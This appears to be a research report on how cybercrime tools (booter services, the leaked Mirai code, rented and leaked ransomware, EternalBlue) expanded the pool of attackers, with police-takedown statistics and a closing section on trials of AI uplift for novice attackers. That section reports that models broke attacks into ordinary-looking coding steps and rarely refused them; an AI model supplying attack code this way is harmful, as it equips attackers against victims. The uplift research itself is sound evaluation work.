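| Booter | Dates covered by the log | Attacks | Attacks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| booter.io | March to September 2014 | 285,414 | 1,700 |
| vDOS | May to July 2016 | 169,845 | 2,000 |
| Webstresser (partial log) | October 2017 to February 2018 | 412,059 | 3,100 |

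By 2019 the largest booter was carrying out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day, according to Professional Security.

The vDOS database held tens of thousands of users. Brian Krebs, who reported the leak, said vDOS's operators had made more than $600,000 in two years, or about $25,000 a month. At $20 a month each, that would be only 1,250 paying customers at a time, so most of the accounts had probably lapsed or never paid. Each paying customer would have ordered one or two attacks a day. On these rough figures, this one booter had around ten times as many active customers as Blackhole, the leading exploit kit, which had about 100.

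The reported number of accounts has kept growing. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that European authorities identified about 75,000 users after an operation against more than 50 domains in April 2026. Security specialists said a single booter, NightmareStresser, had more than 550,000 users. Greig says people used it for hundreds of attacks after 2022, while *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) says hundreds of thousands. The larger number is much more plausible, since vDOS customers launched 100,000 attacks in under two months.

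Even when users average one or two attacks a day, some can launch far more. In 2023, a booter that police had already closed received a surge of about 500 requests a day for six weeks, most of them from a single customer's software. Vu and colleagues suspect the customer was a reseller, who buys attacks in bulk and sells them under another name. The operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, personally launched 594 attacks on 181 targets, out of a reported 1.7 million attacks launched through his site.

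Most of the people police have caught were in their late teens or early twenties. A LizardStresser customer was 17 when he pleaded guilty, and the two men arrested for allegedly running that site were 19. Titaniumstresser's operator was also 19 when a British court sentenced him, and Netspoof's operator was 20. Most of these people were operators, who may well be older than their customers. Police, who have seen the customer databases, believe most customers are minors.

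Collier and colleagues cite an analysis in which home users made up 89% of booters' American victims and 98% of their British ones. Of the four factors of harm, booters greatly increased two, the number of attackers and the number of attempts, while the loss from most attacks was a few minutes without the internet.

Few booter customers seem to know much about hiding their identity online. After police seized dozens of booters in December 2022, Vu and colleagues logged 2.7 million visits to the closed sites. Only about 2% came through public proxies or similar services, and none came through Tor, the best-known tool for browsing anonymously. Some visitors had probably just read about the seizures, but a clientele of careful professionals would probably have used these tools more often.

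### What police action achieved up to 2019

Collier and colleagues wanted to know whether arrests, court cases and takedowns reduced the number of attacks. Their main data came from honeypots that pose as the badly configured servers used in reflection, so they record which victims booters are attacking. They also collected the running totals that booters display on their own websites. They then modelled the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019 with a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary a lot from week to week. In simplified form, the model is

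$$\log E(y_t) = a + bt + s_t + \sum_k c_k D_{k,t}$$

where $y_t$ is the number of attacks in week $t$, $b$ is the long-term trend, and $s_t$ allows for the month and for Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. $D_{k,t}$ equals one during the weeks after event $k$ and zero otherwise. The coefficient for the FBI's operation in December 2018 was −0.393, and since $e^{-0.393}$ is about 0.68, there were 32% fewer attacks than the model would otherwise expect.

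Five events coincided with significant falls. The last column of the table multiplies the size of the fall by its length.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
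| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The closure of a HackForums section reduced attacks the most relative to the size of the market at the time. HackForums was where booters advertised and customers compared them, and its owner shut the section after a phone call with an FBI agent. The FBI's 2018 operation prevented more attacks in total because the market had grown a lot by then. Sentencing had no consistent effect. Two cases coincided with falls in attacks, but other court cases in those years did not, and other events around the time of the Mirai sentencing make its effect hard to isolate.

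These links are weaker than the statistical tests suggest. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below their model's prediction, then matched them to events. With about a dozen arrests, sentences and closures in under three years, some would have fallen near a dip by chance. The differences between countries are more persuasive. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge.

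*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found less encouraging results for the FBI's operation, using traffic data from internet providers and a major exchange point where networks connect. Booters sent less traffic to the servers used for reflection, but the traffic that reached victims and the number of attacks did not change significantly. Collier and colleagues suggest that the study missed some of the effect because it covered only October to January and did not account for the season. If attacks normally rise over Christmas, no change would mean that the operation prevented some of them.

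From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. In 2017 the trend line for attacks had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the slope fell to −0.1 for the UK and rose to 6.8 for the US. The advertisements were the cheapest measure, costing a few thousand pounds according to Vu and colleagues.

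The campaign is a better test than most because the US served as a comparison. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS in the month the campaign began, but in the model that sentence is associated with only three weeks of fewer attacks on the UK, while the number of attacks stayed flat for about eight months. Collier and colleagues infer that the earlier growth had come from new customers and that the warnings deterred them. This evidence still comes from one campaign in one country, and similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe later had mixed results.

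### The takedowns since 2022

On 14 December 2022, the FBI and its partners seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, police seized 11, nine of which they had already seized in December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. The operators had learned to buy a new web address and restore the site faster.

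Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by 20 to 40% after the first operation, for six weeks at most. Hiesgen and colleagues had been unable to tell whether the police caused the dips they saw. For comparison, Vu and colleagues also estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. The table converts their coefficients to percentages and marks changes that were not statistically significant as "Unclear".

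| Source of the count | Christmas 2021 | December 2022 takedown | May 2023 takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −37% | −39% | +27% (unclear) |
| AmpPot honeypots | +24% (unclear) | −43% | −33% (unclear) |
| Netscout, a security company (reflection and similar attacks) | −18% | −16% | +3% (unclear) |
| Booters' own totals | −9% (unclear) | −13% | 0% (unclear) |

Two of the four sources recorded a drop of about the same size a year earlier. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 figures as an upper limit on the takedown's effect, but they point out that attacks fell significantly in all four sources only after the takedown. The police probably reduced attacks that winter, but by less than the headline figures.

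(The booters' totals are useful for trends at best. They added up to about 55 million attacks a week before the takedown, more than a hundred times what Netscout recorded. Netscout counts only the more severe attacks on participating customers, but that is a very large gap.)

The booters that returned did so quickly, but their new addresses drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though operators announced them on the messaging service Telegram. The number of attacks still recovered. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both operations, and small new booters replaced those that had gone. Some attackers may also have switched methods.

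The NCA also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that they were dealing with the police. These sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that they were valuable mainly because they made customers wonder whether the next site was also run by the police. Customers may have become more suspicious, but attack numbers did not stay down for long. Seizures have continued since, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department took down NightmareStresser, having already seized one of its domains in 2022.

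### Mirai before and after the release

A booter's customers depend on its operator, but novices can become operators themselves when somebody publishes the attack software, as happened with Mirai in 2016 and later with leaked ransomware code.

Mirai took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying 62 common combinations of username and password, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one person can direct. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it from August 2016 to February 2017. They monitored a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses to detect infected devices searching for new victims. They also used honeypots and a program that posed as an infected device to receive the operators' commands.

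The Mirai botnet infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. On 21 September its operators hit Krebs's website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, one of the largest attacks on record. Nine days later, one of Mirai's authors posted the source code on HackForums, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy.

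Competitors appeared quickly. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests up to 33 operators, though one person could have run several groups. People added new passwords to the code, and some modified it to attack other kinds of device. Operators also fought each other. Mirai removed rival programs from the devices it infected, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers.

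On 21 October, three weeks after the release, one of the new groups attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach. The attack commands were aimed at servers that Dyn ran for Sony's PlayStation network, and they came among attacks on other gaming services. This suggests that the attacker was targeting gaming services, possibly over a quarrel about a game, and did not intend the wider outage.

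The group that attacked Dyn showed no sign of having improved the published code, but it generated more traffic to its control servers than any other group, including the original botnet. Another group kept adding passwords and ranked only 19th of 33. These rankings are rough because they are based on traffic from one American internet provider's customers, but they suggest that an operator could succeed without being able to develop the software further. The Dyn group may still have been skilled and seen no need to change code that worked.

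The number of infected devices did not rise in step with the number of operators. It briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, when somebody added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, then fell to about 100,000 by late February as providers fixed or blocked vulnerable equipment. If 33 operators had shared those 100,000 devices equally, each would have had about 3,000, compared with the 200,000 or more that the original group had controlled. The release let more people attack, but the supply of insecure devices limited their combined capacity. The main gain in capacity came from the new exploit, and adding it required more skill than running the published code.

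Splitting a botnet among more operators doesn't reduce harm in proportion to the size of each part. A few thousand devices can knock a household or a small game server offline, and 33 operators have more people they want to attack than one does. Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, many of them connected with games such as Minecraft and Runescape. No comparable count exists from before the release, so the total may have risen or fallen.

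The release also makes it harder to tell how much HackForums reduced attacks by closing its booter section four weeks later. Collier and colleagues measured a 30% fall, but some of it could be attackers moving from booters to Mirai. The study's honeypots would have missed nearly all of Mirai's attacks, because fewer than 3% of them used reflection. Collier and colleagues started collecting the booters' own totals only in November 2017, so those can't show whether attackers moved.

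### Boredom, motive and deterrence

Once anyone could buy an attack for $20 or copy a botnet's code from a forum, a lack of skill no longer explained why there weren't even more attacks. Part of the reason is that operators still have to replace seized domains, maintain servers, take payments and deal with unhappy customers. In slides for their 2019 study, Collier and colleagues describe the people who manage the servers as having mid-level administrative skills and doing "tedious and low-status" work. They recommend that police concentrate on these server managers.

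Collier and colleagues say in *Intervening in the market for DoS-for-hire services* that most booters fold within weeks, so a "lifetime" subscription often lasts no longer than that. When police close one booter, its customers can overwhelm a smaller one and stop it from working. The market therefore depends on a few suppliers that can do the dull work reliably. Ten of them accounted for 97% of the automated orders that Vu and colleagues recorded at the seized sites, including orders from resellers.

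Customers give up easily. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. When a booter moved to a new address, most visitors did not follow it. Neither step is difficult, and someone with a strong motive would have taken it, but the inconvenience was enough to make many people with a passing grudge stop or go elsewhere.

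Fear of punishment seems to have mattered less. The Justice Department says it has charged 12 people over eight years for helping to run DDoS-for-hire services, so a customer faced little risk of prosecution. Collier and colleagues think the British advertisements worked by contradicting a common belief among customers that booting is legal and does little harm. This explanation fits the evidence better than ordinary deterrence does, since the effect of the advertisements, which involved no arrests, seems to have lasted longer than the effects of several prison sentences. The advertisements also depended on people having to search for a booter, which novices who get help from an AI model may not need to do.

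HackForums members used to mock the British police as incompetent. By 2023, Vu and colleagues found a few posts expressing fear of arrest, and hardly anyone still claimed that booters were legal.

Many operators start as customers, so a teenager's grudge can lead to a small illegal business. Some operators later quit. After the December 2022 seizures, 23 booters never returned. Most of their owners left silently, but two openly gave up, selling their domains and source code or looking for freelance work. One advertised experience in half a dozen programming languages. Mafiaboy, who had told the court he hoped for a job in security, later ran a company that tests other companies' networks.

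People can leave the booter market and still commit other crimes. Vu and colleagues note that the forums where booters once found their customers have turned increasingly to fraud and low-level scams. None of these studies followed individual customers, so nobody knows how many former customers outgrew ordering attacks and how many moved on to profitable crime.

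## Ransomware affiliates, leaked builders and EternalBlue

A booter attack usually takes its victim offline for a few minutes, but ransomware can shut down a hospital or a carmaker for weeks. Even a few extra ransomware attackers could therefore do great damage. Since the mid-2010s, criminals have been able to rent ransomware as they had rented exploit kits. Under this arrangement, called ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply software that locks a victim's files, and "affiliates" carry out the attacks and share the ransom with the developers.

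### How the work is divided

The best-documented service is LockBit, which was behind 25 to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023, according to Trend Micro. In May 2025 intruders leaked the database behind the website that LockBit's affiliates used. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, uses the database to reconstruct how an attack worked.

A new LockBit affiliate paid a $777 fee and logged in to a control panel. The affiliate entered some details about the victim and chose a version for Windows, Linux or ESXi, a VMware product that runs many virtual servers on one machine. The panel's "builder" generated a customised copy of the ransomware. After this copy had locked the victim's files, a ransom note directed the victim to a chat page on LockBit's servers, where the affiliate negotiated. The victim paid the affiliate, who passed 20% on to LockBit. LockBit's administrator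 handed over the program that unlocked the files only after this payment. Affiliates never had their own copy of the program, so they could not easily keep LockBit's share.

LockBit's affiliates had to find their own way into a victim's network. They could break in themselves or buy access from a broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the way in. Brokers received about $1 million in 2020, according to SANS, and at least $14 million in 2025, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) by Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis also quotes the firm Darkweb IQ as saying that the average price of access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026.

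At those prices, a beginner could have bought a way into a company and a LockBit membership for about $1,200. But Darkweb IQ describes much of the cheap access as "operationally constrained". For instance, a stolen login might open only one employee's account, while access that gives control of the whole network is still expensive.

The affiliate then had to move from that first machine to the important ones. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly report by a company that helps victims of extortion, found that attackers had moved between machines in 76% of its cases. They mostly did this by hand, with the tools administrators use. An affiliate therefore needs to understand how company networks are connected, find the valuable data and copy it unnoticed. A novice can't buy this skill from LockBit or most brokers, but can work with somebody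 who has it.

Affiliates rarely need to write exploits. Sophos (2026) found that half of ransomware incidents began with malicious email or phishing, 23% with stolen credentials and 18% with an exploited vulnerability. Affiliates do have to negotiate and launder the money, although Chainalysis reports that some groups experimented with AI for negotiation in 2025.

### How many affiliates earned anything

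An international police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took over LockBit's servers in February 2024. The agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) gives the number of affiliates who reached each stage. The database leaked in 2025 allows the same count for later affiliates, who joined a programme LockBit launched after the operation.

| Stage | Records seized in 2024 | Panel leaked in 2025 |
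|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

Up to 114 of the 194 earlier affiliates earned nothing, although the police say they had paid thousands to join. In the later group, 65 out of 75 earned nothing. Some of those 65 may not have been serious, because Gray and colleagues could find only a dozen payments of the $777 fee on the Bitcoin ledger. (Another 29 members had chosen Monero, a currency that outsiders can't trace.)

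An affiliate who earns nothing can still do harm. The 39 who negotiated without success in the earlier group had all attacked somebody.

Gray and colleagues report that the success rate fell 4.7-fold between the two periods, from 54% to 11.5%, but the two rates measure different things. The 54% is the 80 affiliates who received a ransom divided by the 148 who built attacks, which treats each affiliate as one attack. The 11.5% is 18 paying victims divided by 156 successful builds. Counting affiliates in both periods, the rate falls from 41% to 13%, or about threefold.

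Most of that fall happened during negotiation. Two-thirds of the earlier affiliates who negotiated got at least one ransom, compared with 29% of the later ones. If the later group had matched the earlier rate, 31% of all its members would have earned something.

The later affiliates also seem to have been worse at breaking in. The police counted more than 7,000 builds and at least 2,110 victims who negotiated to some degree, or roughly three for every ten builds. The leaked panel showed 81 negotiations from 1,183 builds, or fewer than one for every ten. Gray and colleagues blame a shortage of talent, since anyone can generate a build with a click but infecting a company takes skill. Their explanation is plausible, but affiliates often made several builds for one target, so the number of failed builds overstates the number of failed attacks.

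LockBit's later programme charged a lower fee and did not vet applicants, and a smaller share of affiliates succeeded, but letting in novices may not fully explain the drop. The police had also exposed LockBit's leader and shown that the group kept stolen data after victims paid, which gave later victims a good reason to refuse. The leaked records cover only four and a half months, so some affiliates had little time to finish an attack. Searchlight Cyber adds that the panel belonged to LockBit's lower-tier "Lite" programme, and the main programme's affiliates may have done better.

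Income was very uneven even among the ten affiliates who earned something. Victims paid them $2.46 million in total, but a single payment of about $2.1 million made up 86% of this. The other 17 payments averaged roughly $20,000. After LockBit's share, members earned $26,000 on average, or less than $4,000 without the largest payment, and the typical member earned nothing. Compass Security counted 16 payments in the same leak instead of 18, which makes little difference to the overall pattern.

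One affiliate in the seized records attacked a children's hospital in December 2022. LockBit publicly apologised and said it had expelled the attacker, but the affiliate stayed, built another 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims. The 119 affiliates who negotiated averaged about 18 victims each.

### Fewer payments from more victims

Chainalysis estimates yearly ransom payments from public cryptocurrency ledgers. The table combines its figures from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and the 2026 report.

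| Year | Ransom payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million | 28% |

These totals tend to rise later, as Chainalysis identifies more of the gangs' addresses. It raised its figure for 2022 by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and its figure for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, in which case payments will not have fallen. But the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50% in 2025, so payments did not grow as fast as claimed victims.

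Total payments $R$ depend on the number of victims $V$, the share who pay $s$ and the average payment $m$:

$$R = V \times s \times m$$

Suppose gangs had 100 victims in 2024, of whom 64 paid. If they had 150 victims in 2025 and 28% paid, 42 would have paid. Chainalysis's total for ransom payments fell by only 8%, so the average payment must have risen by about 40%. The median rose much more, from $12,738 to nearly $60,000. This can happen when many small victims stop paying, even if large ones pay no more than before.

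Chainalysis's 28% payment rate is less reliable than the totals. ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025) reports that 28% of Coveware's clients paid in early 2024, while Chainalysis gives 63.8% for that year. Coveware's clients are companies that sought professional help, so they may not be typical. Their payment rate fell only to 23% by the third quarter of 2025. Chainalysis's much steeper drop may partly reflect how gangs report their victims, since the incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims in 2025 or copied names from other gangs' websites.

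Other counts also show that most victims now refuse to pay. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites a Verizon report in which 69% refused. It also cites negotiation cases at the security company GuidePoint, where fewer than 21% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents in that quarter ended without a payment.

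Victims may refuse to pay because they have become better at restoring their systems and because regulators discourage payment, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Some newer gangs also use badly written ransomware, so specialists can unlock victims' files for free.

Many gangs have also stopped locking files and only threaten to publish stolen data. This saves work, but the victim can keep operating and can't check whether the gang deletes the data after payment. The gang Cl0p pioneered mass attacks of this kind in 2021, when it stole data from over 100 organisations through a flaw in file-transfer software. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of those victims paid. By the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when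 data theft was the only threat.

The number of victims has kept rising. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point showing that gangs listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that another tracker, Comparitech, counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter. The typical payment is volatile. Among Coveware's clients, the median rose from $150,000 to $400,000 between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the average fell from $1.88 million to $1.03 million because the second quarter had included a few very large payments.

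Small gangs also account for a growing share of victims. Check Point counted 117 gangs in total in the third quarter, 42 of which had never claimed a victim before. The ten largest had 49% of the victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. That averages about 139 victims for each of the top ten and 13 for each of the others.

The 42 new gang names could come from novices setting up their own gangs or from experienced affiliates changing names. Chainalysis thinks police action against large gangs scattered their members into smaller ones. Pogorelec reports that researchers have suggested LockBit's former affiliates moved to its rivals and never came back. Because a gang can easily change its name, the 42 new names could represent far fewer than 42 new groups of people.

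At least one recent gang seems to have had very young leadership. In October 2026 Spanish police arrested a 16-year-old whom they suspect of leading KillSec, a ransomware service that relied on stealing data. Reddick (2026) reports in *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* that the group had launched around 1,000 attacks since 2024 and that at least half succeeded, according to the authorities. Another suspect, thought to be a developer, had turned 18 in August. KillSec often broke into systems through flaws in cloud storage. A 16-year-old who can run such a business may be highly skilled, so this case is better evidence about the age of attackers than about their ability.

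### Leaked ransomware code

A novice doesn't need a ransomware service if the service's software has leaked. In September 2021 a developer for the Babuk gang published the source code for its ransomware, including a version for ESXi. An attacker who locks an ESXi machine can disable dozens of a company's servers at once, but few criminals knew how to write ransomware for ESXi.

Hardly anyone seemed to use the code at first. But from the second half of 2022 to the middle of 2023, SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten families of ESXi ransomware built on it. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for a distinctive misspelled message in Babuk's code and compared each program it found with the original. Ten families is a minimum, since a programmer could have removed the message.

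Some of the users were small gangs, which made few changes to the code. But one of the families came from Conti, a large gang with middle managers and a human resources department. Leaked chats show that in early 2021 Conti was struggling to get its own ESXi ransomware to work. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and it shared code with Babuk. SentinelLABS could not prove that Conti had copied this code from the leak, since the gangs may have shared code or hired the same developer. If Conti did copy it, the leak helped one of the most capable ransomware gangs as well as novices.

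LockBit's builder leaked in September 2022. Anyone with a copy could then generate the ransomware without joining LockBit or giving it 20% of each ransom. The security company Kaspersky later collected 396 LockBit samples, 312 of them made with the leaked builder, according to Masterhacks. In 77 of the samples, the ransom note did not mention LockBit or gave different contact details, as Dark Reading's *Cybercriminals Harness Leaked LockBit Builder in Wave of New Attacks* reports.

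One of these came from a previously unknown group that called itself the National Hazard Agency and demanded $3 million. It gave the victim an email address and a chat account because it had no negotiation website like LockBit's. Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* names two more users of the builder, Bl00dy and Buhti, and SC Media adds a third, GetLucky.

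Most of the samples used the builder's default or nearly default settings. Kaspersky thought their makers had been in a hurry or were perhaps lazy. Novices would also keep the defaults, as would experts who were happy with them, so the settings don't show how skilled the makers were. The number of samples also doesn't show how many attackers there were.

Nobody has published what these groups earned. A demand for $3 million doesn't show that anyone paid, and the record of LockBit's own affiliates suggests that most people who run the software never collect anything. Unlike those affiliates, users of the leaked builder had no well-known name to frighten victims and no administrator to step in when the unlocking program failed.

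The leaks probably added fewer attackers than the number of new families suggests, because ransomware was already cheap to rent. Anyone who could break into a company and spread through its network would have had little trouble joining a service, and Babuk's code would have been of little use without those skills. The leaks probably mainly helped people who already had those skills and wanted to keep the whole ransom, or who needed a working ESXi version.

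### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue automated the step that affiliates still do by hand. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker run code on another machine without a password. Hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers stole it from the US National Security Agency and published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

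Ordinary criminals picked up EternalBlue quickly. Within days, internet scans found tens of thousands of machines with DoublePulsar, a hidden entry point from the same leak. The security company Proofpoint later found that by early May someone was using both tools to spread Adylkuzz, a program that secretly used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. Adylkuzz slowed the machines but did no lasting damage, and hardly anyone noticed it at the time.

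WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May, was ransomware in the form of a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. It slowed only after a British researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before running. Registering the address turned out to work as an off switch. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

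An earlier version of WannaCry suggests what would have happened without the EternalBlue exploit. Symantec found that the attackers had used nearly identical ransomware in February, March and April, but it spread through stolen passwords and reached only a few organisations. EternalBlue was the main addition in May, and the attacks grew into a worldwide outbreak within weeks. This is much stronger evidence of uplift than a rise in attacks after a tool's release, though these attackers were working for a government.

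NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers broke into a Ukrainian company that sold tax software and hid the malware in an update. Once inside a network, it spread using EternalBlue and a second stolen exploit, as well as passwords it collected from infected machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine to multinational companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, and Russia denied it.

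EternalBlue probably mattered less to NotPetya than to WannaCry. The stolen passwords let NotPetya infect even patched machines, and the break-in at the software company was itself a serious operation. Russia's military might well have done similar damage without the leak.

Some parts of each attack didn't need a state's resources. WannaCry's makers left in the off switch and had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. A competent criminal programmer could probably have attached a published exploit to ransomware. Few criminals had a reason to, because a worm that hits so many victims at once draws intense police attention and brings in little money. WannaCry's victims had paid only about $140,000 by the time its makers moved the money that August.

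Novices had less opportunity. Metasploit added an EternalBlue exploit in May 2017, which let unskilled users attack one vulnerable machine at a time, but they would have had to write a worm themselves. No one known to be a novice has caused an outbreak of similar size.

### Who causes the largest losses

The damage figures in the next table are rough and come from different methods. The NotPetya figure is a White House estimate, and the WannaCry figure is a widely quoted estimate by Cyence, a company that modelled cyber risks for insurers.

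| Attack | Probable attacker | Estimated damage | Ransom collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | $4 billion | $140,000 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia's military | $10 billion | About $10,000 |
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | Criminals | Over $100 million | None |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Criminals | $2.5 billion | Not known |

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the carmaker's production lines in several countries, cost about three times as much as all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. Ransoms are only part of what victims lose, and nobody has a good total for the rest, but the comparison suggests that a few events make up a large share of the harm. If so, the number of attackers matters less than who can cause one of those events.

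Suppose 1,000 attacks happen in a year. One costs $2.5 billion and the others cost $1 million each, for a total of about $3.5 billion. Newcomers then add 500 attacks. If they can carry out only $1 million attacks, the total rises by $500 million, or 14%. If they are as likely as anyone else to cause a disaster, it rises on average by $1.75 billion, or 50%. The harm they add therefore depends heavily on whether they can do the rare, very expensive kind of damage.

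EternalBlue supports the more reassuring view of novices. A powerful tool became available to everyone, and the enormous losses came from two already capable, government-backed groups. Counting the novices who used EternalBlue in May 2017 would have been almost no help in predicting where the damage would come from. However, two attacks based on one leak are a small sample, and governments seldom have a reason to cause this much indiscriminate damage.

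The criminal cases are less reassuring. ASIS International links the attack on MGM to the ransomware service ALPHV and to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young English speakers. Chainalysis also blames Scattered Spider for the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which cut the company's market value by hundreds of millions of pounds. British police later arrested four people aged 17 to 20 on suspicion of involvement in that attack and two other attacks on retailers.

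Scattered Spider's members were good at impersonating employees and persuading help desks to reset passwords, but they may well have been novices at programming. Renting ransomware from a service, instead of having to write it, let them cause losses that few people with their technical skills could have caused ten years earlier.

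## Experiments on novices who use AI

Criminal records rarely show how skilled an attacker was or what they could have done without the tool. Experiments can show both, because researchers choose the participants and decide who gets the tool. Several teams have run such experiments with AI since 2024.

### What a good experiment needs

The participants have to be real novices, and a control group has to work without AI. The control group should have a search engine and the usual free hacking tools, since novices without AI would have those too. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random. Otherwise the keenest people might choose the AI, and their keenness would look like an effect of the AI.

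*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The researchers registered their plan before the trial began, so they could not later pick whichever measure made AI look most or least dangerous.

The equivalent in computer security is a finished attack on a practice machine. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a method that is easier to repeat with each new model. Its paper *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* measures how far text-based models can assist with three kinds of crime. But good advice is of little use to a novice who can't follow it, so testing only the models' answers may overstate the danger.

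The order of the tests matters too. In 2024 Meta recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking computers and half novices (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). They first attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as well (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Anything they learned in the first stage would have helped them in the second, so this design can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice. Meta's novices also had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, which many beginners are not.

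Most trials leave out a useful third group, in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the person is adding anything. A proposal summarised on PREreview, a site for reviews of new research, would compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone.

### Eight tasks for script kiddies

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try. The tasks covered five of the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue and needed few resources. The team broke each task into smaller steps, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. A model might refuse to write a whole attack but still write each part, because each part looks like ordinary programming.

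The team tested ten models from four families, all from mid-2025 or earlier. The models rarely refused a step, even when they identified the danger in a separate test. Most produced working code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was the closest to ready for use.

Thirty-eight novices then made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-generated code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code had made no difference, the chance of them completing more steps in at least seven tasks would have been about 3.5%.

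A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with AI code would beat one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the effect was not statistically significant. This is probably because the study was small, with 101 attempts spread over eight tasks and two conditions, or only about six per combination.

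The weaker participants gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean. If the team ranked people by their unassisted results, the bottom group would include some who had had a bad day and would have improved the next time anyway.

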